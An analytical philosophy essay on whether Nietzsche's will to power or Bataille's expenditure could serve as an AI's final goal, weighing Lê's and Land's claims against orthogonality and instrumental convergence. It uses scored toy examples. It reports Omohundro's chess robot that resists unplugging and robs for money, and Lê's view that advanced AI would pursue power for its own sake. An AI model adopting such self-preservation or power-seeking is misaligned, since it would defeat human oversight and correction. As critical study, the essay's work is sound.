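# Will to power, expenditure and machinic desire as claims about an AI's final goals

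## What has to be translated, and into what?

Vincent Lê, an Australian philosopher, argues that a sufficiently advanced artificial intelligence may come to pursue power for its own sake, whatever goal its makers gave it. More intelligence, inventiveness and resources help an agent achieve almost any goal, so pursuing any goal already means pursuing them. In *Artificial Will*, Lê (2025) calls them "power", a term taken from Friedrich Nietzsche, and suggests that an autonomous machine might discard its programmed goals and pursue power as "an ultimate end in itself". Lê made a stronger claim in the earlier *What AI Wants*, that any sufficiently advanced intelligence "would surely recognize" its assigned goals as means to the only end worthy of it, "power for power's sake".

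The German philosopher Nietzsche (1844–1900) used "will to power" to mean a striving to grow, master and overcome resistance. He attributed it variously to drives, to life and to everything. Lê quotes mainly from notebooks that Nietzsche never published. His sister Elisabeth took charge of his papers after his collapse in 1889 and published a selection as *The Will to Power*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Nietzsche* describes her editing as not well founded.

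The French writer Georges Bataille (1897–1962) thought that living things and societies take in more energy than they need and must get rid of the rest. He used "expenditure" to mean spending this surplus with no return. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari treated desire as impersonal production by connected parts, whereas most people think of it as a person's wish for something missing.

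The English philosopher Nick Land applied these ideas to capital and computers. The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’* reports that the investor Marc Andreessen counts him as a "patron saint". Accelerationism is roughly the view that people should speed up the upheavals of capitalism and technology instead of resisting them. Lê finished a doctoral thesis on Nietzsche and machine intelligence at Monash University in 2024, and has also written a book on Land, *Unknown Lands*. Hurst (2026) described the book's Melbourne launch in *Land Down Under*.

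### Final goals, instrumental goals and utility functions

"An end in itself" has a fairly exact meaning in the literature on AI risk. It is a final goal, or terminal goal, which an agent pursues for its own sake. An agent pursues an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. For a collector who takes a night job to pay for stamps, the stamps are a final goal and the wages are an instrumental one, so the collector would quit the job if stamps became free.

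Decision theorists describe final goals with a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number. The agent multiplies the number of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and takes the option with the highest total, which is its expected utility. Suppose a machine can end up with no paperclips, ten or thirty (paperclips are the field's stock example of an arbitrary goal), and its utility function gives these outcomes 0, 0.4 and 1. It has a choice of two gambles:

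- Gamble A gives a 90% chance of ten paperclips and otherwise none. Its expected utility is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.36.
- Gamble B gives a 50% chance of thirty and otherwise none. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

The machine takes gamble B. A second machine, for which ten paperclips are nearly as good as thirty, might give ten the number 0.8. Gamble A is then worth 0.72, and the second machine takes it. Both machines follow the same rule, which doesn't determine which outcomes get the high numbers. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the general point that maximising expected utility is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. As the LessWrong article *Utility function* explains, the numbers measure how strongly an agent pursues one thing relative to others, and doubling all of them changes nothing. Utility is therefore not a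 further thing that the machine pursues.

Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a tree, and power can enter it in two places. The agent chooses at some forks and chance decides at others. Every path ends in a final outcome, and the utility function assigns numbers only to these outcomes. An agent with more and better paths still open to it has power in the instrumental sense, and the value of that power depends entirely on the outcomes within reach. But the outcomes may themselves differ in how many computers or factories the agent controls. If the agent assigns higher numbers to outcomes where it controls more, power is its final goal, because nothing comes after a final outcome that the power could help bring about. The tree can therefore represent Lê's conclusion, but this doesn't show that the conclusion is likely.

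According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), expected utility is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, but it faces unresolved challenges, including goods that nobody can rank against each other and reasonable aversion to risk. Real systems also may not contain a utility function. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong distinguishes a utility function that programmers write into a machine from one that an observer uses to summarise its preferences, and gives neural networks and humans as examples of agents that do not run on the first kind. A claim about "the" final goal of such an agent already involves some interpretation.

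### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Lê's main opponents are the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom and the American writer on AI Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the orthogonality thesis its usual form, that an agent of almost any intelligence, high or low, might in principle have almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. Since a search for good plans can serve any goal, Bostrom sees no obstacle to a superintelligence whose sole final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. The thesis has small exceptions, since a very dim system could not hold very complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

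In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that, for any goal people could work out how to achieve, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or confused about itself. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong form with aliens who offer humanity vast wealth for every paperclip it makes. People could plan how to make paperclips without special difficulty, and an agent that simply wants paperclips could plan at least as well.

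Both forms rule out what Yudkowsky calls inevitablist theses, such as the claim that any AI, however built, will end up with its own survival as its only final end. The bold version of Lê's argument is a thesis of this kind. The cautious version says only that a machine might pursue power for its own sake, which orthogonality allows, so citing the orthogonality thesis does not refute it. The thesis also tells us little about how likely different goals are. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes defenders of the thesis for moving from "such agents can exist" to "high intelligence makes no goal likelier than another". Someone could accept the first statement and still think that most AIs people actually build will want power.

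Armstrong's defence of the thesis, as he framed it, has a second gap. It does not cover the desire to become more intelligent for its own sake, which is the

 case most in dispute and the one that concerns Land and Lê. Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence ("I want to be much less efficient!") and so cannot go with every level of it. His restricted version excludes all such goals, including the desire for more intelligence. He made the exclusion to deal with self-defeating goals, and it does not support the idea that intelligence brings a desire for more of itself.

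A recent objection goes further and denies that intelligence and values can be separated. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve an organism's needs, so evolved intelligence always carries values with it. Bostrom could grant this for organisms. He expects even an intelligent alien to care about food, injury and offspring, because it too would have evolved, but he denies that an artificial mind must care about any of them.

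The other thesis, instrumental convergence, is common ground. It holds that agents with very different final goals would still share many instrumental goals. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) listed efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Bostrom lists self-preservation, protecting one's final goals from change, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. Tarsney suggests that "power" covers many if not all of these. However, philosophers dispute how much the formal arguments for the general claim establish.

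Omohundro's usual example is a robot that values nothing except winning chess games. An unplugged robot wins no games, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. Money buys chess books and tutors, so it also has a reason to get money, by robbery if necessary. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, calls such subgoals "drives". *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) uses the word to mean only "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom dislikes the term because it suggests an urge of the kind people feel and sometimes resist. He remarks that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, even though filing one is useful. Nietzsche's drives are different from Omohundro's. Katsafanas (2013), in *Nietzsche’s Philosophical Psychology*, describes a drive as a disposition that gives an agent an evaluative orientation, so that it influences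 what the agent finds worth doing. The chess robot protects its plug because it calculates that this will help it win at chess, and the example doesn't require it to value the plug in any other way.

Land takes over Omohundro's list of drives, which Omohundro derived as means, and treats them as the only ends there are. Malcolm Pollack's blog post *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017) quotes the key sentence from Land's "Against Orthogonality": "Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes."

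### Four claims in "intelligence wants power"

Much of the dispute is over sentences like "intelligence wants power", which are badly underspecified. "Intelligence" might refer to one machine, every possible machine or a population of competing machines. "Wants" might describe behaviour or a motive, and some people use it as praise. The sentence can express at least four different claims, and someone with good evidence for one may have none for the others.

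The claim may describe a tendency for systems to end up regularly with more resources and more control as they become more capable. This can happen without anything in the system representing power or caring about it. To test the claim, researchers would take many systems with different tasks, put obstacles in their way, and see whether the more capable ones keep gathering resources. Exceptions count against it. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Where thinking takes a lot of resources and good advice is easy to get, an agent may have reason to settle for less intelligence, so a statement of the tendency has to include the conditions under which it holds.

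Read as a claim about goal content, the sentence means that the agent would pursue power even when it led to nothing further. Ordinary power-seeking can't establish this, because an agent that wants paperclips will also seize factories. A better test is a case where gaining power wouldn't serve the other goal. For example, a machine might know that it will shut down for good in an hour, with no successor, and have time either to gain control of a factory it will never run or to make one last paperclip. If paperclips are its final goal, it will make the paperclip. If it takes the factory, and keeps making similar choices when the details vary, that is some evidence that it values power for its own sake. Some philosophers doubt that every system's goals can be separated so cleanly from the rest of its thinking, but the test at least shows what Lê commits himself to with the phrase "an ultimate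 end in itself".

A claim about selection is a claim about a population. Suppose a hundred firms each run a trading program, and every year the firms with the poorest results replace theirs with copies of the programs that accumulated the most capital. After some years nearly all the programs will be ones that accumulate capital, and an observer could fairly say that the market favours power. The evidence for such a claim consists of differences between agents, some way of copying them, and a record of which kinds spread. It need not include the agents' motives. The surviving programs might hold accumulation as a final goal, pursue it as a means, or merely have a habit that happened to be profitable. Land appeals to a history of this sort when he writes that nature "has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value". Even if he is right about that, an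 instrumental value that becomes a final one need not be power, since the values that Pollack credits to evolution include love, loyalty and honour.

Finally, someone may say that intelligence wants power and mean that it ought to want power, or that a future of ever-growing intelligence would be good. Experiments and population records can't settle this alone. Yudkowsky cites David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who observed that writers on morality pass from "is" to "ought" without explaining the step. Getting from "sunlight is warm" to "I should go outside" requires a further premise, such as that it is better to be warm. In *Artificial Will*, a book chapter from Urbanomic, Lê argues that Bostrom and the "neorationalist" philosophers (chiefly Reza Negarestani, who holds that a true intelligence freely revises its own norms) refuse to look for goals in the nature of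 intelligence because they fear deriving values from facts. Yet "all intelligent systems pursue power" is a factual claim, and Hume's point gives no reason to deny it. His point applies only when someone goes on to conclude that these systems are right to pursue power.

Lê's boldest sentence includes that step implicitly. The claim that an advanced intelligence "would surely recognize" its given goals as means is a prediction about what it will come to pursue, while the claim that power is the sole end "worthy of it" is a value judgement. Either could be true while the other was false.

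Nietzsche, Bataille, and Deleuze and Guattari were not writing about the final goals of artificial agents. To apply their theories to such agents, we first have to decide which of these four claims each theory's account of drives is supposed to support.

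## What would it mean for an AI to have Nietzsche's will to power as its goal?

Nietzsche never wrote a treatise on the will to power. His published remarks about it are short, and most come up in arguments about other subjects, such as biology, free will or the history of punishment. An engineer giving a machine this goal would need to know what counts as more or less power, and Nietzsche gives several conflicting answers.

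### The published remarks and the notebooks

In section 13 of *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Nietzsche warns psychologists against treating self-preservation as the basic instinct of living things. He thinks a living thing "seeks above all to discharge its strength" and usually survives as a side effect, which would make self-preservation less basic than its high place on Omohundro's list suggests. He objects partly because positing such an instinct explains behaviour by a purpose that biology could do without, so it would be odd if he meant discharge as another purpose. A stretched spring discharges its strength when released without aiming at anything.

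He returned to the subject in section 349 of *The Gay Science*, which he added to the book in 1887. He argues there that the struggle for existence is an exception, because nature is mostly a place of surplus and even reckless waste, and that living things usually struggle over growth, expansion and dominance. In section 360, he separates two kinds of cause: a store of force ready to be used somehow, and whatever sends that force in a particular direction. He compares them to a barrel of gunpowder and a match, and he counts people's aims among the matches. The passage doesn't mention the will to power by name, but it makes it harder to turn Nietzsche's theory into a final goal, because a final goal favors some outcomes over others and a store of force can be released in any direction.

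Section 19 of *Beyond Good and Evil* comes closest to describing what it is like to will something. Nietzsche thinks "willing" is one name for sensations of the state we are leaving and the state we are moving towards, a ruling thought, and above all the emotion of giving a command. The person who wills commands something within himself and also identifies with the part that obeys, so he enjoys "the triumph over obstacles" as his own doing. This pleasure comes with success at whatever he was trying to do, and Nietzsche doesn't claim that anyone acts in order to get it. Nietzsche adds that the body is a society of many "souls", so it isn't obvious whose will is in question.

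Nietzsche's most ambitious published passage about life is in the *Second Essay* of *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887). While discussing punishment, he argues that a thing's present use is a bad guide to how it began. He thinks the practice of punishment is older than its purposes, although people assume that someone invented it in order to punish, just as they assume that the eye came into being in order to see. Stronger forces have repeatedly taken the practice over and put it to new uses, of which he lists eleven, including deterrence, compensation and public festival. He writes that ends are "only signs that a Will to Power has mastered a less powerful force". He then attacks the English philosopher Herbert Spencer, who defined life as adaptation to circumstances. Nietzsche considers adaptation secondary and the will to power the essence of life.

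Lê could find some support here, since a machine's original purpose would not bind whatever took it over later. But the new purpose comes from the stronger party, which might be a rival firm or another program, and the machine need not want anything. Nietzsche also describes power in this passage as imposing ends on things, and doesn't list it among those ends.

Nietzsche is blunter in his notebooks. In one note he proposes that every other motive derives from the will to power, and that organisms strive for more power, while happiness only accompanies gaining it. Lê quotes another: "to will at all is in effect to intend to become stronger". The case for treating power as a universal goal would be considerably stronger if Nietzsche had published these sentences. But a notebook is weak evidence of what its owner believed, because people use notebooks to try out ideas, copy down other people's,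 and set up views they plan to attack. In the *Genealogy*, Nietzsche announced a major work titled *The Will to Power*, but he never produced it.

The note on self-preservation that Lê quotes is nearly the same as section 13 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, so the point doesn't depend on the notebook. Other notes conflict with each other. One says that all the processes of life aim at accumulating strength. Another, a few pages later in the published selection, says that the will finds its happiness in being discontented and needs opponents and obstacles. An AI built to follow the first note would hoard strength, while one built to follow the second would seek out conflict and difficulty.

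### Everything, life or the mind?

Commentators also disagree about how much of the world the doctrine covers. Heidegger and Jaspers took it as metaphysics, a theory of what everything fundamentally is. The broadest claim that Nietzsche printed is in section 36 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, and it takes the form of a chain of suppositions:

1. Suppose that the only reality we have direct access to is our own drives and passions.
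2. Good method tells us to explain as much as possible with one kind of cause before we bring in a second.
3. If we believe that the will causes anything, we should therefore try out the hypothesis that it is the only cause, and that even mechanical events are will acting on will.
4. Suppose, further, that we could trace all instinctive life, including nourishment and reproduction, back to one basic form of will, the will to power.
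5. We would then have earned the right to call all force will to power.

Nietzsche doesn't say that the conditions hold, and his own views make one of them look doubtful. The third step needs the will to be a real cause, but in section 19 he treats the belief that willing is enough to produce an action as an error. He says people make this error because they think of themselves as a single "I".

In a famous notebook entry, Nietzsche drops the suppositions and describes the world as a fixed quantity of force. Priest (2025), in *The End of the Will to Power*, goes through the entry phrase by phrase and objects that Nietzsche gives no argument, so "we might as well believe the opposite".

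Even if the cosmic doctrine were true, an engineer would learn nothing from it about a machine's goals. A machine that maximises paperclips, a machine that wants to be switched off and the paperclips themselves would all be will to power. If the total amount of force is fixed, one part of the world can gain power only at the expense of another, and the doctrine doesn't specify which part to look at.

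The claim about life is narrower and fits the *Genealogy*, *The Gay Science* and section 13 better. Some scholars treat it as a conjecture in biology and connect it with the physiology of Nietzsche's time, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche* places the idea of the will to power as the engine of organic development among his "purely speculative" stories. To extend the claim to a computer, one would have to show that the computer is alive in the relevant sense. Nietzsche has in mind functions like nourishment, growth, excretion and reproduction. A data centre draws electricity and gives off heat, but people supply the electricity and build any new data centres.

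A third view treats the will to power as part of human psychology. In section 23 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche describes psychology as the study of the forms that the will to power takes. The American philosopher Maudemarie Clark is a leading opponent of the cosmic reading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her earlier work denies that the doctrine makes any claim about the world and takes it to express Nietzsche's values, while a later paper with David Dudrick belongs with the psychological readings. If the doctrine is a hypothesis about human motives, it applies to a machine only so far as the machine's motives resemble ours. If it instead expresses Nietzsche's values, someone who shares them might decide to build a power-seeking machine, but nobody could use them to predict that a machine will seek power.

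Scholars disagree about what Nietzsche meant by the will to power. *The Will to Power as Naturalist Critical Ontology* rejects the interpretations of Heidegger, Clark and the two philosophers discussed next, and defends a different one.

### Power as a way of pursuing something else

Suppose the psychological reading is roughly right. In its simplest version, every drive aims at power, whatever it seems to aim at. This is close to what Lê needs, but it fits poorly with how Nietzsche explains people's behaviour. He appeals to revenge, guilt, cruelty, vanity, curiosity and much else, and he seems to mean these as different explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two other accounts as the main options in recent scholarship. On both, power concerns how a drive pursues its aim.

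John Richardson holds that drives have many different aims and that willing power is how they pursue them. A drive with will to power strives for growth in its own activity and in its control over whatever that activity involves. For example, a potter with a strong drive to make pots wants to handle more difficult clay, throw taller vessels and get reliable results from an unpredictable kiln. These would all increase her power, but specifically her power as a potter. Commanding an army would also give her power, but it wouldn't further her drive to make pots.

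Richardson's account of why drives aim at power may not carry over to machines. *Nietzsche on Power and Value*, a critical article in *The Agonist*, objects that it relies on a neo-Darwinian picture of drives. If drives aim at power because of their evolutionary history, a machine with a different history needs a different explanation.

Bernard Reginster interprets the will to power as a will to overcome resistance. A climber who walks past the cable car, for example, wants to reach the summit and also wants it to be hard to reach. Reginster thinks Nietzsche developed this idea in reply to Arthur Schopenhauer, whom he had admired when he was young. Schopenhauer thought life was not worth living because the will can never be finally satisfied. If people want the struggle as well as its result, the lack of final satisfaction is a weaker reason for despair. The reading has a lot of textual support,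 but much of it comes from Nietzsche's notebooks.

Katsafanas combines the two ingredients. On his view, to will power is to keep seeking out and overcoming resistance in pursuit of some end. He argues that all human action has this aim built in, and he tries to derive norms from it. A reviewer of his later book *The Nietzschean Self*, in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, calls the claim about action "rather incredible". Leffler (2016), in *The Foundations of Agency*, argues that ordinary desires explain many of the cases for which Katsafanas brings in drives, and that some actions aim to avoid resistance. Someone who moves a chair closer to the fire does not hope the chair will be heavy. Such examples are so common that the universal claim seems very unlikely, even for people, but they don't count against the weaker claim that some drives work this way.

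On Richardson's, Reginster's and Katsafanas's readings, an agent that wants power must also want something else. A wall is an obstacle only to someone who wants to be on the other side, and control has to be control over something. Nietzsche makes a similar point against Schopenhauer in his notebooks, where he writes that if we take away what a will is directed at, we are left with an empty word. This is a problem for the idea of "power for power's sake", at least if power is supposed to be the only thing the agent wants.

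### Three ways to score power

A designer could ignore the scholars and pick a quantity. Suppose a machine runs a shipping company and has three plans for the next ten years. It can buy ports and rent them out. It can charter ships on short contracts, so it can change its business at any time. Or it can open a passage through the Arctic ice, which will cost most of its money. The designer scores each plan by the resources and options the machine has at the end, and by the resistance it overcomes on the way.

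| Plan | Resources held | Options open | Resistance overcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy ports | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Charter ships | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Open the Arctic passage | 2 | 4 | 9 |

A machine whose utility function counts resources buys the ports. One that counts options charters ships, and one that counts resistance heads for the ice. Each pursues power for its own sake in some ordinary sense of "power", but they act differently from the start.

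If we add up the columns, the choice depends on how they are weighted. With equal weights, the totals for the ports, the ships and the Arctic are 14, 14 and 15, so the machine goes to the Arctic. If resources count double, the totals are 24, 18 and 17, and it buys the ports. If options count double, they are 17, 22 and 19, and it charters the ships. The designer has to choose both the weights and the units, because there is no natural rate of exchange between the columns.

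**Resources.** The resource score fits the notes in which Nietzsche writes about accumulating strength. It is also easy to measure, which is probably part of its appeal. But it leaves out the use of power. A machine that bought ports and kept them closed would score as well as one that ran them. Merely hoarding resources doesn't fit section 13, where a living thing discharges its strength, or one of the notes that Lê quotes, where the will to power is a desire "to apply and exercise" power.

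The designer also has to specify whose resources count toward the score. Lê writes that a higher type of being would sacrifice itself if doing so could lead to something more inventive. A machine scored only on its own resources would never do this, because it would have none after its destruction. If its successor's resources also count, its goal is no longer simply power for itself, and the designer must say what makes something a successor.

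**Options.** The option score resembles *empowerment*, a measure used in research on artificial agents. Empowerment is the maximum amount of information that an agent's actions could carry into what it senses a fixed number of steps later. When actions have certain results and the agent can tell all the resulting states apart, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states it can reach. Eight reachable states give 3 bits, and four give 2 bits. Eight doors into the same corridor give 0 bits, because the choice of door doesn't change where the agent ends up. Actions with random effects also contribute little. Empowerment therefore measures effective control, which a count of available actions would not.

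Having more options is fairly close to the control in Richardson's account, but it isn't tied to any particular activity. A potter who qualifies as a dentist gains options without getting better at pottery. An agent that maximises options also has reason to avoid commitments, since most commitments rule out other options. It may end up with a strong reason not to act on most of the many options it has.

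Richardson's word "growth" causes a further difficulty. A designer might score the increase in control each year instead of the final level. Suppose control starts at 2. If it ends at 6, the yearly gains and losses add up to 4 whatever happens in between, so ranking histories by total net growth is the same as ranking them by final level. To reward growth itself, the designer could count the gains and ignore the losses. But then a machine whose control goes from 2 to 6, back to 2 and up to 6 again scores 8, while one that goes to 6 and stays there scores 4. The first machine scores twice as much only because it lost what it had gained and then regained it.

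### Resistance and whole histories

The resistance score is the best candidate for representing Reginster's reading, but it has the same problem in a worse form. The Arctic passage scores 9. If the machine can instead stay at home and pick locks it has fitted to its own doors, at one unit of resistance per lock, it can get a higher score than the Arctic passage by picking ten locks.

Even if obstacles that the machine made for itself didn't count, it could still provoke a competitor into blocking its ships, or leave a small leak alone until it was difficult to fix. It is hard to write a rule that separates making an obstacle from failing to prevent one. Another option is to count only resistance to something that the machine independently wants. This excludes the locks, unless the machine wants to get through the doors, but a machine that wants to deliver freight could still block its own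 channel by sinking a barge.

Self-made obstacles don't always mean that something has gone wrong. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but nobody thinks she has misunderstood her goal when she uses a club. Nietzsche writes in his notebooks of a force that seeks out obstacles to overcome them. But self-made obstacles may be much more harmful when the player is a machine that controls ports, and the score gives the machine no reason to limit itself to harmless ones.

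Resistance also doesn't fit the usual kind of utility function, which assigns numbers to final outcomes, as in the tree Tarsney uses. The climber and the cable car passenger end up on the same summit, so if the outcome is only "at the summit", both must get the same number. Striving also ends at final success, so a machine that cared only about the end state could not care about striving at all. On Reginster's reading, the utility function has to assign numbers to whole histories. Decision theory permits this, since an outcome may include a record of how the agent reached it, but the designer then has to specify how the parts of a history add up.

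Suppose a history's score is the total resistance the machine overcomes, added up year by year. If histories can go on forever, any endless struggle has an infinite total, so the machine can't rank one above another. The standard remedy is a discount factor. The first year counts in full, the second is multiplied by the factor, the third by the factor squared, and so on. Three histories then score as follows.

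| History | Resistance overcome each year | Total with factor 0.5 | Total with factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One great victory | 9, 0, 0, 0, … | 9 | 9 |
| Steady struggle | 4, 4, 4, 4, … | 8 | 40 |
| Rising difficulty | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 4 | 100 |

With a discount factor of 0.5, the machine prefers to win once and have nothing left to do. With 0.9, its ranking is exactly reversed. The second ranking is surely closer to what Reginster and Katsafanas have in mind, since on Katsafanas's account the agent perpetually seeks resistance. But the preference for continuing depends on the discount factor as well as on the value the machine places on resistance, and Nietzsche doesn't specify a discount factor.

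The total still says nothing about what the resistance is resistance to. To put that back, the designer can give the machine an ordinary goal and add a bonus for difficulty:

*score = freight delivered + λ × resistance overcome in delivering it*

Here λ (lambda) sets how much each unit of resistance adds to the score. Suppose the easy route delivers 10 loads with a resistance of 1, and the hard route delivers 9 loads with a resistance of 6. The scores are 10 + λ and 9 + 6λ, which are equal when λ is 0.2. The machine takes the hard route if λ is higher than that and the easy route if it is lower. The formula gives the same result if the machine created the hard route itself by sinking a barge in the easy one.

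Of the candidates, this is the closest to Reginster and Katsafanas, but it still changes their idea slightly. It makes difficulty a second good, for which the machine leaves some freight undelivered. On Richardson's account in particular, power is the way the potter goes about making her pots, not a further thing she weighs against them. A score over histories might reproduce most of her behaviour without describing her motive correctly.

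A machine built on this formula would be strange and possibly dangerous, but delivering freight would still be one of its goals. Lê expects an advanced intelligence to discover that such a goal was only ever a means to power, but this machine would not have discovered that. If it gave up freight and every other goal of that kind, it would have no resistance left to overcome.

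## Can Bataille's expenditure be something an AI maximises?

Nietzsche thought that a living thing seeks above all to discharge its strength. Georges Bataille, who published a book on Nietzsche in 1945, built a theory of economics around a similar idea. Economists mostly study how people produce and acquire wealth, but Bataille wanted to know how they get rid of it. Iwano, in *L'« économie générale » et le don solaire*, finds the basis of the theory in "expenditure for the sake of expenditure", which sounds a lot like Lê's "power for power's sake". Expenditure looks easier to turn into a final goal, since a designer can count burnt goods more easily than they can measure how much resistance has been overcome.

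### Spending as the purpose of production

Bataille first set out the idea in "The Notion of Expenditure", a 1933 essay reprinted in *The Bataille Reader* (Botting and Wilson 1997). He complains that people judge every activity by what it adds to production or survival and treat pleasure as a concession. He divides consumption into the minimum that people need to stay alive and keep working, and expenditure, which includes luxury, mourning, war, religious cults, monuments, games, the arts and non-reproductive sex. He thinks that these activities, in their original forms, have no end beyond themselves, and that the loss must be as great as possible for them to have their full meaning. A diamond necklace, for example, has to cost a fortune, so even a beautiful imitation is almost worthless.

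In this essay Bataille treats production and acquisition as means. He thinks people secure their subsistence so that they can spend freely, much as the stamp collector takes a night job to buy stamps. The essay therefore supports reading expenditure as a final goal, at least for human societies, and the phrase "as great as possible" sounds like an instruction to maximise.

Bataille's main example is the potlatch, which he took from the French sociologist Marcel Mauss. Among the Tlingit, Haida, Tsimshian and Kwakiutl peoples of the north-west coast of North America, a chief would give a rival enormous gifts to humiliate him and oblige him to reply later with a larger gift. A chief could also destroy his own wealth in front of the rival, for example by throwing precious copper bars into the sea. Bataille reports that one Tlingit chief cut the throats of some of his slaves, and that the rival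 answered by killing a greater number. According to Mauss, the ideal was to give a potlatch that nobody could return.

### Why the surplus has to go somewhere

In *The Accursed Share* (1949, English translation 1988), Bataille gave the theory a physical basis. The sun supplies the Earth with energy and gets nothing back. A living thing normally takes in more energy than it needs to stay alive, since otherwise it could neither grow nor reproduce. A calf puts the excess into growth. When its growth slows, it becomes sexually mature, and the excess goes into the restlessness of the bull or the pregnancies and milk of the cow. Reproduction lets the group keep growing after the individual has stopped, until the group runs out of room too, as duckweed does when it covers its pond. For life as a whole, the limit is the size of the biosphere. Excess that growth can't absorb "must necessarily be lost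 without profit", and the only choice is whether to lose it gloriously or catastrophically.

Bataille calls the study of this whole flow of energy "general economy". Ordinary economics starts from a firm or a household with limited ends, whose usual problem is scarcity. Bataille agrees that an individual always risks running short, but he thinks living matter as a whole has the opposite problem of always having too much energy.

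For Bataille, nature squanders energy through eating, death and sexual reproduction. A field of potatoes yields far more calories than the same field used for cattle, and a tiger is a more extravagant use of sunlight than either. Human technology makes new room for growth, but Bataille thinks it later produces an even larger surplus. In his history of modern Europe, industry absorbed most of the excess between 1815 and 1914, and the two world wars then destroyed it on an enormous scale. To avoid a third world war, he wanted the United States to give wealth to poorer countries such as India and ask for nothing in return.

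The Aztecs are Bataille's example of a society that spent its surplus deliberately. They built pyramids and sacrificed people on top of them, mostly prisoners of war. Each year they chose one very beautiful captive, let him live like a lord, worshipped him as the image of a god, and then cut out his heart. Bataille thinks sacrifice permanently takes a useful thing out of use, in this case a man who could have worked as a slave. So spending "gloriously" can be as cruel as a war, and an AI scored on the amount it spent would have no reason to spare people.

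The physical part of the argument is stronger than the history. Bataille himself says that the First World War broke out before industrial growth had really reached its limits, even locally, which makes it hard to explain the war as the release of a surplus that had nowhere else to go. The duckweed example is also a problem, because once the plant has covered the pond, the energy it would have used to reproduce leaves as heat, and nothing glorious or catastrophic happens. Bataille replies that pressure on a whole planet is uneven and so sets organisms against each other. That may help to explain competition between species, but it doesn't show that a society without festivals or monuments will have to fight.

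### Sovereignty

In the 1950s Bataille wrote a further volume, published only after his death, about what he called sovereignty. In his sense a person, rather than a state, is sovereign when he consumes beyond what he needs and enjoys the present "without having anything else in view". He calls it servile to use the present for the sake of the future. Bataille describes a worker who turns bolts for a car that someone else will drive for pleasure. The worker does this for a wage, spends the wage on food, and eats so that he can work. He may say that he drinks a glass of wine because it gives him strength, but Bataille thinks he drinks it to escape this circle for a moment.

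Wealth is not enough for sovereignty. A beggar may be as close to it as a great nobleman, and Bataille places the careful bourgeois furthest away. The obstacle is what he calls *project*, meaning any way of living that puts existence off until later. He counts even the hope of salvation as a project, and considers it the greatest one.

Here he seems to have moved away from the 1933 essay. Expenditure could be the purpose of production, but sovereignty can't be the purpose of anything without becoming a project. In a passage from his book on Nietzsche, quoted in Epoché Magazine (2024), Bataille writes that "human entirety", an earlier form of the same idea, would be "annihilated by the mechanism of motivation" if it defined itself as a motive.

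### Two senses of "utility"

Bataille attacks "utility" throughout, but he uses the word to mean usefulness, so his attack doesn't rule out utility functions. A hammer has utility in his sense because somebody will use it to put up a shelf. The numbers in a utility function only represent preferences, and a preferred outcome can be completely useless.

Suppose a chief can trade a copper bar for blankets, keep it, or throw it into the sea. If he most prefers to throw it into the sea and least prefers to trade it, we can represent his preferences by assigning a utility of 2 to sinking it, 1 to keeping it and 0 to trading it. Sinking the bar then has the highest utility, even though it is the least useful option and the chief gets nothing back for it.

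A utility function can therefore represent a taste for waste, but Armstrong's distinction between built-in and observed utility functions suggests two ways it can do so. An observer could assign utilities to the choices of a man who smashes things on impulse, provided those choices were consistent enough. The man would never have to think about the future, so he might still be sovereign in Bataille's sense. A machine that calculates expected utilities, however, is always weighing future outcomes, and that looks very much like a project.

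### Saving up in order to waste

A designer who wants a machine to maximise expenditure must first decide what counts. The score should probably include only losses that bring nothing in return. If it included all the energy that ends up as heat, and Bataille is right that all energy is spent in the end, every plan for a given supply of energy would get the same score, and the machine would have no reason to prefer one plan to another. But counting only losses without return is hard to do in practice, since Bataille admits that real life contains no purely productive or purely unproductive expenditure.

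The machine starts with a stock of goods of size 1. Whatever it doesn't destroy grows by 10% each period, and the process ends after 20 periods. Its score is the total amount it destroys. The first column of numbers below gives the undiscounted totals, and the other two give totals with later periods discounted.

| Plan | No discounting | Factor 0.95 | Factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy everything at once | 1 | 1 | 1 |
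| Destroy each period's growth, then the stock | 3 | 1.58 | 0.91 |
| Save everything and destroy it at the end | 6.73 | 2.41 | 0.82 |

Under the second plan, the machine destroys 0.1 in each of 20 periods and then the original stock of 1, for a total of 3. Under the third, the stock grows to 1.1^20, or about 6.7. Without discounting, a machine whose goal is to waste as much as possible would therefore start by guarding its stock and trying to get more, as Omohundro would predict for almost any goal. For 20 periods, nobody could tell it from a machine whose goal was to own things.

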